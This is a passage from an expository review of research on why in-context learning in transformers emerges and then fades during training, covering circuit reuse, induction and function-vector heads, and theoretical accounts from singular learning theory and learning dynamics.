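A second test avoids the problem by using the model's output. Anand and colleagues had Pythia-1.4B complete arguments of the form "All K are M. All M are R. Therefore, all K are", where the right answer is R, and compared the probabilities of R and M. With ordinary letters, accuracy approached 100 percent over training. When they replaced K with a token the model had never seen, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance.

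A language model trained on natural text did lose a narrow form of ICL. Ordinary training text contains no tokens with random embeddings, so losing this ability barely affects the model's performance there. The loss matters more for rare tokens. In a synthetic version of the noun-and-adjective task, networks trained on very uneven data did well overall but failed on the rarest words. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little difference, although regularization had preserved conditional ICL in the Omniglot experiments.

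Anand and colleagues preserved structural ICL with active forgetting, which resets all the embeddings to random values at regular intervals, for example every 1,000 steps. The resets erase what the embeddings store, so the network continues to need the context, but it also can't memorize anything in them. If the resets stop after an initial period, the network memorizes common words and still handles new ones from context.

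They also adapted the method to the already trained GPT-2 large. They ran 2,000 more training steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10 percent of the tokens with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after each step. Accuracy on arguments with an unseen token rose from 0.02 to 0.927, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.923. The same amount of ordinary training left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance.

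### Large language models

Singh and colleagues, who did not test large language models, warned that small models trained on ever more data might lose ICL without their developers noticing. They suggested that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural language might have delayed the loss.

Further training can make a language model answer from a newly memorized fact even when the context contradicts it. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on a small set of facts about where certain people live. When the input said that one of these people lived in a different city and asked where they lived, the original model always gave the city in the input, but the retrained model sometimes gave the memorized one. This doesn't show that ICL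 fades in general during the main stage of training, when a model learns from a broad mixture of text.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, examined that main stage directly by testing successive checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). These models suit the question because their developers trained them on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard formula recommends for the best use of computing power.

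On ten common datasets, including sentiment classification and mathematical word problems, the large models' accuracy with correctly labelled examples in the input remained stable across training. They did not show the one-way decline seen in small networks.

The result was different when the context conflicted with the model's memory. Wen and colleagues took eight text-classification tasks and swapped the labels in the examples, for instance labelling favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". A model that follows the examples should swap the labels too. During training, the models switched back and forth between the swapped labels and the usual ones, even after trillions of tokens, rather than gradually losing the ability to follow the examples. On one set of film reviews, the small models consistently gave the usual labels, while the large ones often followed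 the examples.

The sharpest swing came in a related test, where the input contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the sequence. After 5 − 4 = 1, 7 − 5 = 2 and 9 − 6 = 3, for instance, the model must answer 20 − 13 with 7 and not 4. OLMo3-32B scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. The wrong answer comes from continuing a pattern in the context, so this isn't memory displacing the context, but it does show that a behaviour can disappear completely and return between checkpoints.

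The swings also appear in the probabilities of the answers, and a single further training step barely changes those probabilities, so measurement noise doesn't explain the swings. Across checkpoints, accuracies on two sets of film reviews with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43. A checkpoint that followed the examples on one set often failed to do so on the other, so the whole model doesn't seem to switch between two states.

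Tests on finished models can't show whether an ability has faded. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights a few examples with reversed labels, and none ever classified correctly under the reversed meanings. The models may have lost this ability during training or never had it.

### From a lost behaviour to lost parts

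When ICL disappears from a network's answers, the accuracy curves don't show whether training has dismantled the circuit behind it, because they measure only the output.

Suppose that, on the swapped-label test, an induction circuit adds 2 to the logit for 12, the label in the context, while stored associations add 5 to the logit for 7. The network answers 7 every time and scores zero, even though the circuit works as well as ever. If the stored contribution fell to 1, the score would jump to 100 percent without any change in the circuit. Small shifts in such a balance could produce swings like those in OLMo3. That model's accuracy on the arithmetic test returned within about 20 billion tokens of the collapse, and ordinary mathematical word problems showed no comparable drop. Training therefore probably did not destroy the model's ability to calculate and then rebuild it.

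A drop in accuracy on the ordinary ICL test is harder to explain this way. The test compares only the scores for 0 and 1, so a strong stored preference for 7 doesn't affect the result. If accuracy falls to chance, the context no longer reliably raises the right label above the wrong one. But a failure in just one part of the circuit could cause this. If the induction head stopped attending to the label after the earlier K, the answer would be lost, but the previous-token head could still be marking that label's position as coming after K, and the induction head's output matrix could still be capable of copying the label.

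In at least one case, the parts themselves changed. Dragutinović and colleagues read the weights of their one-layer network directly and found that, at the peak of ICL, the attention matrices resembled a solution the team had derived mathematically. That solution compares the query with each labelled point and gives nearby points more influence. By the end of training, the matrices no longer appeared to carry out that computation. The evidence from GPT-2 large is more ambiguous, because its rapid improvement on unseen tokens could mean either that training reconnected existing parts or that 2,000 steps were enough to build new ones. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ablate and patch the same heads before and after the improvement.

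## What remains of the in-context circuit after the switch

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning (ICL) in a small transformer and compared the same attention heads before and after it faded. The transformer has two layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The task is a smaller version of the Omniglot task from the 2023 experiments. Each input contains two labelled drawings and a query, and during training one of the drawings shows the query's character. The data contain 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each.

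### Four tests for three strategies

The network can solve the training inputs by ICL, by in-weights learning (IWL), or by context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). CIWL ignores the drawings in the context and uses stored associations to choose between the two labels there.

In the made-up inputs below, K and M again have the labels 7 and 12 during training. The last three columns show the answer each strategy would produce.

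| Type of input | Examples in the context | Query | ICL | CIWL | IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | K 7, M 12 | K | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ICL test | K 31, M 5 | K | 31 | none | 7 |
| CIWL test | R 7, S 12 | K | none | 7 | 7 |
| IWL test | R 3, S 9 | K | none | none | 7 |
| Flip test | K 12, M 7 | K | 12 | 7 | 7 |

A network that passes both the ICL test and the CIWL test could normally use either strategy. The Flip test, a version of the swapped-label test from 2023, shows which one dominates because the two strategies give opposite answers on it. The researchers compare only the scores for the two labels in the context. Accuracy near 1 means ICL dominates, and accuracy near 0 means CIWL does. During training, Flip accuracy rose well above one half and then fell towards 0.

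Pure IWL would also produce a low Flip score, so the IWL test is needed to check whether the network still depends on the context. In a run 16 times as long as the main one, the network gave the right label in only 0.08 percent of cases when the context did not contain it, compared with about 0.008 percent for guessing among 12,800 labels. When the context did contain the right label, the network ranked it above the other label 98.74 percent of the time. The network had memorized which label goes with which character, but it could rarely produce the label unless the context contained it.

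The network does little pure recall, and most of it bypasses the attention heads. With all the heads switched off, the query's vector passes straight to the final matrix, and the network still favors the right label in 62.46 percent of cases. Cutting only this direct route lowers accuracy from 98.74 to 96.72 percent, so the heads carry out nearly all of CIWL.

### The layer that changed and the layer that stayed

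At the peak of ICL, the network contains an ordinary induction circuit. On the input "K 7, M 12, K", a first-layer head records at the 7's position that a K came before it, and a second-layer head at the query uses this record to find and copy the 7. In the main run, three first-layer heads did the recording. When Singh and colleagues ablated them at checkpoints between about 3 million and 15 million training inputs, accuracy on the ICL test fell to chance.

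After the switch, according to the team's conference slides, the second-layer heads still attend from the query to the right label and copy it, but the first-layer heads now attend to their own position. At 7, for example, they attend to the 7 and no longer to the K beside it.

The researchers suspect that the first layer has learned to turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its class. The position of 7 would then carry a K-like vector again, this time from memory, and the second layer could make the same comparison as before. They could not confirm this directly, partly because it is hard to separate the heads' contributions. On average, each second-layer head puts about 80 percent of its attention on the right label, but the heads differ on individual inputs. Sharpening one head's attention improves its answers when it is the only head active, but often makes the network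 worse when all eight are active.

Attention patterns can look alike while the underlying weights differ, so Singh and colleagues tested the layers by building networks from two checkpoints. In one series, they combined the second layer and final matrix from the end of training with the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. Apart from the abrupt change early in training, these hybrids behaved much as the original network had at the checkpoint that supplied the first layer. ICL rose and faded on nearly the same schedule, even though the second layer came from a network that had stopped using ICL. In the other series, they put an early first layer into later checkpoints, and the later networks behaved like the early one. On the Flip input "K 12, M 7, K", a late network answers 7, and an early first layer shifts its answer towards 12.

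The second-layer heads are the clearest observed case of a reused part. They worked first within the ICL circuit and later within the CIWL circuit, with little meaningful change to their weights. The former previous-token heads now do something else. Swapping whole layers can't show whether the matrices of these heads keep any trace of the old pattern.

Whether the second-layer heads are also vestigial depends on how precisely we define their old function. They still find the label whose position matches the query and copy it, but they no longer copy the label next to the matching drawing, although they still can when given the right first layer.

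It is uncertain how far this case generalises. In a two-layer network without MLPs, ICL emerged when the network could learn its own encoding of position, but not with either of two standard fixed encodings. Different random starting weights changed the timing but not the overall course. Adding MLPs gave similar results on the main dataset. But with only five drawings per class, ICL faded and then returned, so the researchers kept to networks without MLPs.

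### A dependence that a one-layer network does without

CIWL doesn't require two layers. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the same data, and it learned CIWL just as well as the two-layer network. All its heads came to attend from the query to the right label and copy it. The network never learned ICL, as expected with only one layer.

The second layer of the larger network could in principle work the same way. The residual stream carries each label's original vector past the first layer, so a second-layer head could match and copy labels without using anything the first layer adds. To test this, the researchers removed the first layer's outputs from the second-layer heads' inputs but kept the original vectors. Removing the outputs only from the values, which determine what a head copies, reduced accuracy from 98.7 to 59.3 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Removing them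 only from the keys, which determine where a head attends, reduced accuracy to 57.5 percent.

The result for the keys makes sense if the first layer turns labels into typical drawings, because without that layer nothing at the position of 7 would resemble K. The result for the values is more puzzling, because the label's own vector is still there to be copied, and the heads of the one-layer network copy labels from such vectors.

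The second layer developed as part of an induction circuit with the first, so CIWL may have inherited a dependence on both layers that it didn't need. But the same dependence could arise without any ICL. Gradient descent trains both layers together, and the loss doesn't penalise a network for spreading a computation over two layers when it would fit into one. If the first layer happens to put useful information into the residual stream, the second will learn to use it.

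Removing the same inputs in a two-layer network that learned CIWL without ever using ICL would separate these explanations. The historical explanation would gain support if the network's second layer still worked without the first. If the network instead showed the same drop, the dependence could be explained without ICL.

### Control runs without in-context learning

Singh and colleagues trained such networks for other purposes. In one run, they blocked ICL by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, then trained the network on the standard data. CIWL developed on almost the same schedule as usual, so ICL is not a necessary step towards it. In another run, they trained a network on inputs like those in the CIWL test, which ICL cannot solve. Their appendices include accuracy curves for the blocked run but don't report the effect of removing first-layer input from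 the keys or values in either kind of network. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the dependence between the layers is a vestige of ICL.

The controls are relevant to the origin of the shared second layer, because they show that ICL emerges more easily when it is not the only workable strategy. A network trained on data that only ICL can solve, with the labels reassigned at random for every input, made little progress over tens of millions of inputs. The same kind of network acquired ICL quickly on the standard data, where CIWL is also possible.

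A plausible reason is that learning CIWL helps build a second layer that ICL can also use. To test this, the researchers froze the second layer and the final matrix from the end of the standard run and trained the first layer on the ICL-only data. The network learned ICL rapidly. But that second layer had earlier been part of an ICL circuit, so its usefulness might have been left over from that period.

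They then repeated the experiment with second layers from the run on CIWL-only data, which had never supported ICL. Second layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million inputs allowed ICL to develop, but those from very early or very late in the run did not. A second layer suited to ICL can therefore form in a network that has never shown ICL.

Training on CIWL alone produces second-layer heads similar to those in the standard run, at least for a while, which complicates the claim that the standard run's heads are left over from ICL. Those heads served ICL while it dominated and CIWL afterwards, but a vestige in the strict sense must exist because of its old contribution. Both strategies probably shaped them.

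The second layer taken at the end of the standard run still supports ICL, but second layers taken late in the CIWL-only run do not. Singh and colleagues suggest that the CIWL-only layers have specialised too far because their data permit only CIWL. The standard data can still be solved by ICL, which could be enough to keep the second layer general. A past role in ICL might also help preserve that ability, but the runs differ in both data and training history, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

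The researchers also switched the CIWL-only network to the standard data at various checkpoints. ICL appeared for a time and then gave way to CIWL if the switch came early, but it did not appear if the switch came later. ICL thus benefits from a partly formed CIWL circuit, but a complete one prevents it from emerging. Singh and colleagues call this interaction "coopetition", since the two strategies cooperate through the second layer and compete for the first.

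It can also be easier to predict which function a strategy needs than which heads will perform it. When the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with the three recording heads disabled throughout, ICL still emerged, only slightly later, and faded somewhat more slowly. Other heads must therefore have taken over the recording.

### A toy model of shared parts

To express these interactions mathematically, Singh and colleagues built a model that consists of just four vectors, a, b, c and d. Gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

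L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

where a\*, b\*, c\* and d\* are fixed target vectors. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, the array of all products that take one entry from each vector, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of an array. The first squared difference is the loss of the ICL mechanism, and the second is the loss of the CIWL mechanism. Because each mechanism is a product, it works only if all its vectors are right, just as an induction circuit needs all its pieces.

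Both mechanisms contain b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The vectors a and d represent the two competing uses of the first layer. The last term equals α‖a‖²‖d‖², so it is zero only if a or d is zero, and α sets how strongly it pushes one of them toward zero. The constant μ₁ gives CIWL its long-run advantage, because a perfect ICL mechanism still leaves a loss of μ₁ times the CIWL loss, while a perfect CIWL mechanism reduces the first part of the formula to zero.

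In the main simulation, a, b and c have 20 entries each and d has 160, which makes d slower to learn. Both μ₁ and α are 0.1. The ICL loss drops first, as a, b and c approach their targets. The CIWL loss, at about a tenth of its weight, continues to pull d towards its target. Since the formula multiplies the ICL loss by the CIWL loss, the gradient that holds a in place weakens as CIWL improves. The competition term then drives a to zero, and the ICL loss rises again. The loss is lowest at a = 0, b = b\*, c = c\* and d = d\*, so the shared vectors stay at their targets after the mechanism that first used them is gone.

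The rise and fall of ICL in this model is weak evidence about transformers, because the researchers chose the terms and settings to represent a fast mechanism and a slower one with an eventual advantage. At around 5,000 steps, when the ICL mechanism was almost complete, the CIWL mechanism also briefly got worse before improving again. This setback is more interesting because they had not planned it, and they found a similar one when they went back to the transformer's loss on the CIWL test. They don't fully understand it, but suspect that competition from ICL causes it.

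The model also predicts that if μ₁ is zero, CIWL has no long-run advantage and the faster ICL mechanism remains dominant permanently. Singh and colleagues reasoned that ICL is at a disadvantage because it compares the query with a different drawing of the same character, while CIWL compares it with a label, which never varies. To test the prediction in a transformer, they removed this disadvantage by using exactly the same drawing for the query and its match in the context. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorizing the labels was as hard as before.

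With this change, ICL persisted and accuracy on the Flip test approached 1. The researchers repeated the experiment in the 12-layer setup from 2023 and saw no sign of decline in ICL over about 400 million inputs. The evidence here is less complete, because ICL had only partly faded by then in the comparison run with different drawings. The successful prediction supports the idea that a small difference in final performance decides which strategy lasts, but nobody has measured a quantity in the transformer that corresponds to μ₁.

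### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

In language models, too, some heads that start out doing induction later become part of another mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. After "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", for instance, the output would represent the task of giving a word's opposite. Adding this output to the model's internal vectors while it reads a prompt without useful examples tends to make the model perform the task anyway.

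The comparison covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt gave each head two scores:

- The induction score is the share of attention that a head gives to the token an induction head should copy. They measured it on sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once, and averaged over 1,000 sequences.
- The FV score measures a head's effect on the answer. They gave the model prompts in which the examples' answers were shuffled, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose.

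Heads in the top 2 percent by induction score counted as induction heads, and those in the top 2 percent by FV score counted as FV heads. In seven of the models no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The scores are still related, since in most models a typical FV head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score.

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model to see how this relation develops. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that later became FV heads had induction scores early in training as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. As training continued, their induction scores gradually fell and their FV scores rose. No head moved from a high FV score to a high induction score.

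Ablations show how much the change of role matters for the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20 percent of the heads, replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Because heads' induction and FV scores are correlated, they then ablated induction heads while sparing the top FV heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did no more harm than ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either group had similar effects.

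These results appear to conflict with Olsson and colleagues' evidence that induction heads are the main source of ICL because the two teams measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Induction heads that contribute little to learning a task from examples can therefore still help predict ordinary text.

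Yin and Steinhardt consider two interpretations. In the first, induction is an early stage of the FV mechanism, and some heads switch from induction to the FV mechanism because it works better. This fits the one-way change but doesn't explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores. In the second, FV heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided among more uses. This is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which FV heads without appreciable induction scores still matter a great deal. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still form. Until someone runs this experiment, we can't conclude from the order of events that FV heads need an induction stage.

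A falling induction score also doesn't prove that a head has stopped performing induction, because the score measures only literal repetition. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online interpretability papers, describes heads in later layers that perform a looser form of induction, which the usual score doesn't measure. Such a head might respond to a similar word in place of the original.

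*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some heads copy whole words or names rather than single tokens, and that these heads are important for tasks such as translation. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest of these heads copied individual tokens earlier in training. This may be a second case of induction heads taking on a more abstract role, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

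The evidence for reuse is weaker in these language models than in the two-layer network. Singh and colleagues exchanged weights between checkpoints and found that the old second layer still worked. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the scores of heads at fixed positions, and those scores could change either because training adapted the old matrices to a new use or because it overwrote them. Labels based on scores can also be unstable. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) classified heads by their role in recalling facts and reports an overlap of only 0.2 between the answer-specific heads in the final model and those at the previous checkpoint. The gradual, opposite trends in Yin and Steinhardt's scores are harder to attribute to such instability.

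### Former induction heads that drop out

Some former induction heads take on no new function. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, searched for induction heads at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which each have roughly a billion active weights. Of all the heads found either when the induction circuit formed or at the end of training, only 29% to 33% were found at both points. Some strong early heads had lost their induction behaviour, and others had become induction heads only late in training.

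Xu then ablated groups of heads to test whether those that had left the circuit still contributed to induction. Some now attended from a token to its earlier occurrence, a step induction needs, so they still contributed even though the screen no longer classified them as induction heads. Others had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Ablation indicated that these heads no longer contributed to induction.

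The attention sinks are closer to being vestiges than the reused heads are, because they once served induction and no longer help with it. To count as vestiges, they would also need to have recognisable remains of the induction mechanism in their weights, and attention patterns and whole-head ablations cannot establish that.

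## Why training builds a solution and later abandons it

The networks that lost in-context learning (ICL) ended up with strategies that fit their training data at least as well as ICL had. This helps explain why training ended with those strategies, but not why ICL, the more general method, developed first.

### Ridge regression on the way to a list of known tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case in which the general and the specialized solution both have exact formulas. Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y). Every x is a list of eight random numbers, and

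y = t · x + noise

where t, the task, is a hidden list of eight numbers that stays the same within a sequence. The transformer predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. During training, t always comes from a fixed set of M tasks, so M measures the task diversity. The sequences themselves are always new, so the network can memorize tasks but not sequences.

The general solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the task from the earlier pairs alone:

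t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here the rows of X are the earlier x's, Y lists their y's, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance, 0.125. The specialized solution stores the M tasks and averages them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is that task's total squared error on the earlier pairs. Both solutions use the context, but the specialized one uses it only to weight the tasks it has stored.

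With two stored tasks, one or two example pairs are usually enough to identify which task applies, whereas ridge regression needs about eight pairs to determine eight numbers. For any finite number of training tasks M, the specialized solution has the lowest possible expected loss on those tasks. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, and it does badly on tasks it hasn't stored.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps. The finished networks behaved like the specialized solution when trained on up to 128 tasks, and like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. It began to rise after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 steps with 128. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this "transient ridge" effect earlier.

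To compare the paths of all these networks, the researchers used one task that was in every training set. They gave each checkpoint the same 512 sequences from that task and recorded its 16 predictions on each, giving 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the checkpoints' predictions varied most. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the specialized solution. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight to the specialized solution, those trained on an intermediate number first moved towards ridge regression and then turned away, and those trained on many moved to ridge regression and stayed there.

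The first two directions capture only 27.5 percent of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce smooth turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the turn because it coincides with the lowest loss on new tasks.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings produce the same behaviour. A Bayesian learner doesn't hold a single set of weights. It spreads probability over all possible settings and updates this distribution, the posterior, as samples arrive. After n samples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution depends on its free energy, which is approximately

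F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss, log is the natural logarithm and λ is the local learning coefficient. The region with the lower free energy is the more probable one.

The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. λ is smaller if the weights can move in some directions without affecting the loss. A solution with a low λ leaves many weights free and in this sense is simple.

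Suppose a specialized solution has a loss 0.002 lower than a general one but a λ that is 80 higher. At n = 100,000, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 200 while the extra complexity adds 921, so the general solution is more probable. At n = 1,000,000, the reduction is 2,000 and the addition is 1,105, so the specialized solution is more probable. The two effects balance when n is about 527,000. If the loss gap were 0.001, they would balance at about 1.11 million.

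Carroll and colleagues expected the specialized solution to be both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression when there are few tasks, so training should go straight to it. As the number of tasks grows, the specialized solution should become more complex (higher λ) and its advantage in loss should shrink. Training should then reach ridge regression first, and move on to the specialized solution later as more tasks are added.

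To check the complexities, they estimated λ from finished networks, because it depends on the architecture and a formula such as ridge regression has no λ of its own. Starting from the final weights, they took thousands of small steps, each combining a gradient step, random noise and a weak pull back to the start. The estimate is

λ̂ = 30 × (average loss along the way − loss at the final weights)

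where 30 is a setting of the method. If small disturbances raise the loss a lot, the weights were precisely set.

For networks that ended near the specialized solution, the estimate λ̂ rose with the number of tasks, as predicted, and passed the value for ridge regression around the point where transience begins. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, although a longer list of tasks should raise it further, perhaps because those networks only partly implement the specialized solution. Estimates taken during training are also mixed. In some runs, λ̂ rose sharply around the time the network moved away from ridge regression. In runs with more tasks, the rise was weak or absent, possibly because a general fall in λ̂ late in training hid it.

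### From posteriors to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes a posterior over all weight settings, while gradient descent moves one set of weights step by step. Probability can shift between distant regions regardless of what lies between them, but gradient descent has to cross the space in between. The meaning of n is also unclear. If a new training run started from the weights of an already specialized network, n would be small and the formula would favour ridge regression, but the gradient would not push the network out of a solution with lower loss. The formula can therefore at most help explain what a network reaches from a random start.

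Carroll and colleagues accept that the two processes differ and use the formula only for qualitative predictions. They argue that loss and λ also describe the shape of the landscape that gradient descent crosses, and that flat directions are known to affect the paths of dynamical systems. Earlier work on small networks also found transitions consistent with the Bayesian theory. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some similar principle governs gradient descent, but nobody has formulated it yet.

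One of the paper's own results does not fit the Bayesian explanation. The loss term nL grows faster than the complexity term λ log n, so the solution with lower loss should eventually replace ridge regression for every number of tasks M. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. This could be due to limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

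Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. They used rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to data under stated limits. They assumed that a network prefers simple solutions and learns more slowly as training goes on. After T steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing solution over the general one are

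η = γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

where ΔL is the memorizing solution's advantage in loss and ΔC its extra complexity. They estimated complexity from how far standard compression programs could shrink the code and data needed for each solution. The network's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorization.

They fitted only three numbers for each task: γ, α and a power applied to the complexities. The calculated weight on memorization had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' measured closeness to the memorizing solution in regression, in classification and in a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

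T\* = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss advantage would quadruple the time before the switch. In the urn task, this time grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measured switches departed from the prediction. Networks trained on many tasks also kept drifting slowly towards memorization. Some networks that seem to have settled on a general solution may therefore still be changing, but too slowly to notice.

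The close fit is to the networks' outputs, and another process in which memorization gradually increases could produce similar curves. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that a program's compressed length is a rough measure of what a transformer needs to implement it.

### Which mechanism learns faster

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, by Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy, explains the order of the solutions without assuming a bias toward simplicity. Each input contains 100 labelled items and a query that repeats one of them. In a simplified model, an MLP memorizes the items' labels, an attention head copies the label of the matching item, and the network adds their logits. The two mechanisms share no weights and affect each other only through the remaining error. Once one produces the correct label, the gradient that trains the other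 becomes small.

The attention head improves slowly at first and then forms abruptly. If memorization has not got far, the time this takes barely depends on the number of items in the dataset, whereas the time needed to memorize the dataset grows roughly as that number to the power 0.7. ICL therefore forms first if there are enough items; otherwise the MLP finishes memorizing first and ICL never forms. Nguyen and Reddy predicted from this that the number of items at the boundary would grow as the context length to the power 1.43, and measured an exponent of 1.41 in a one-layer transformer. Near the boundary, runs with different starting weights either acquired ICL fairly early or never did, as the theory also predicts.

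Their explanation of why ICL later fades depends on regularization. After ICL has formed, the loss is approximately

L ≈ c · e^(−w) + ρw²/2

where w is the strength of the attention head's contribution, ρ is the strength of the penalty on w, and c measures how much memorization has yet to explain. The best w satisfies w·e^w = c/ρ. With ρ = 0.001, it is about 5.2 when c is 1 and the network has memorized nothing, 0.57 when c has fallen to 0.001, and 0.01 when c is 0.00001. As memorization slowly improves, the penalty therefore removes the ICL mechanism. Without a penalty, w would keep growing and ICL would stay.

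Weight decay cannot be the cause in every case, because Carroll and colleagues used none and their networks still abandoned ridge regression. Memorizing the tasks lowers the loss in that regression setting. But Nguyen and Reddy's copying head can already give the right answer by finding an exact copy of the query, so its removal must have some cause other than a gain in accuracy. The old and new mechanisms are also not always separate. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning and its successor shared a second layer, so their toy model gives the two mechanisms common parts.

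The number of examples per class also affects how soon memorization catches up. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, by Bryan Chan and colleagues, models a network as

f = α · g + (1 − α) · h

where g answers from memory, h answers from the context, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that can differ from input to input. After m examples of a given query, the best memorizing predictor's loss exceeds the minimum by about ((C − 1)/2) · (log m)/m, where C is the number of possible labels. With ten labels, the excess is about 1.04 nats after 10 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The context predictor has an error that more data cannot remove, because it gives some weight to irrelevant labels in the context.

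The gate should choose the predictor that does better on unseen data. A network cannot measure this directly during training, but each new training example tests the current predictors before the network learns from it. Bryan Chan and colleagues analysed the network's regret, its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. They showed that average regret shrinks towards zero for common gradient methods, so the gate comes to favour the better predictor.

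On this account, ICL should fade class by class, starting with the most common, and should last if memorization is hard. In their experiments, ICL faded sooner for common classes, and it did not fade when they raised the input noise from 0.2 to 0.4. These experiments compared networks trained on datasets of different sizes, which is less direct evidence than following one network through training. The theory does not explain why ICL fades if it can do as well as memorization. Singh and colleagues' runs with identical drawings suggest that ICL may have had a small disadvantage in the original Omniglot task.

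### Competing algorithms and two thresholds

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, by Core Francisco Park and colleagues, uses sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A network can estimate these probabilities from the context, or recognise a chain from training and retrieve its stored probabilities. Either way, it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four algorithms.

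Park and colleagues described each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. Weights fitted on familiar chains also predicted how well the network did on new ones. With 64 chains, estimation from pairs became dominant, then was slowly replaced by retrieval based on pairs, which has a lower training loss.

The weights describe the outputs but don't identify what causes the change. Even the results of changing the architecture can be ambiguous. When Park and colleagues made the network's vectors four times as long, estimation from pairs appeared only with 16 times as many chains. They infer that wider networks memorize faster, since a wider network should still be able to estimate from the context. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw a similar effect when they widened the MLP, and they model it as a smaller penalty on complexity.

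Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, identified the circuits behind these algorithms and found two boundaries with different causes. With fewer than about 94 chains, their two-layer transformer memorized without forming an induction circuit. With more, the induction circuit formed first. The network should eventually replace it with memorization if there are up to about 7,000 chains, and keep the general solution if there are more.

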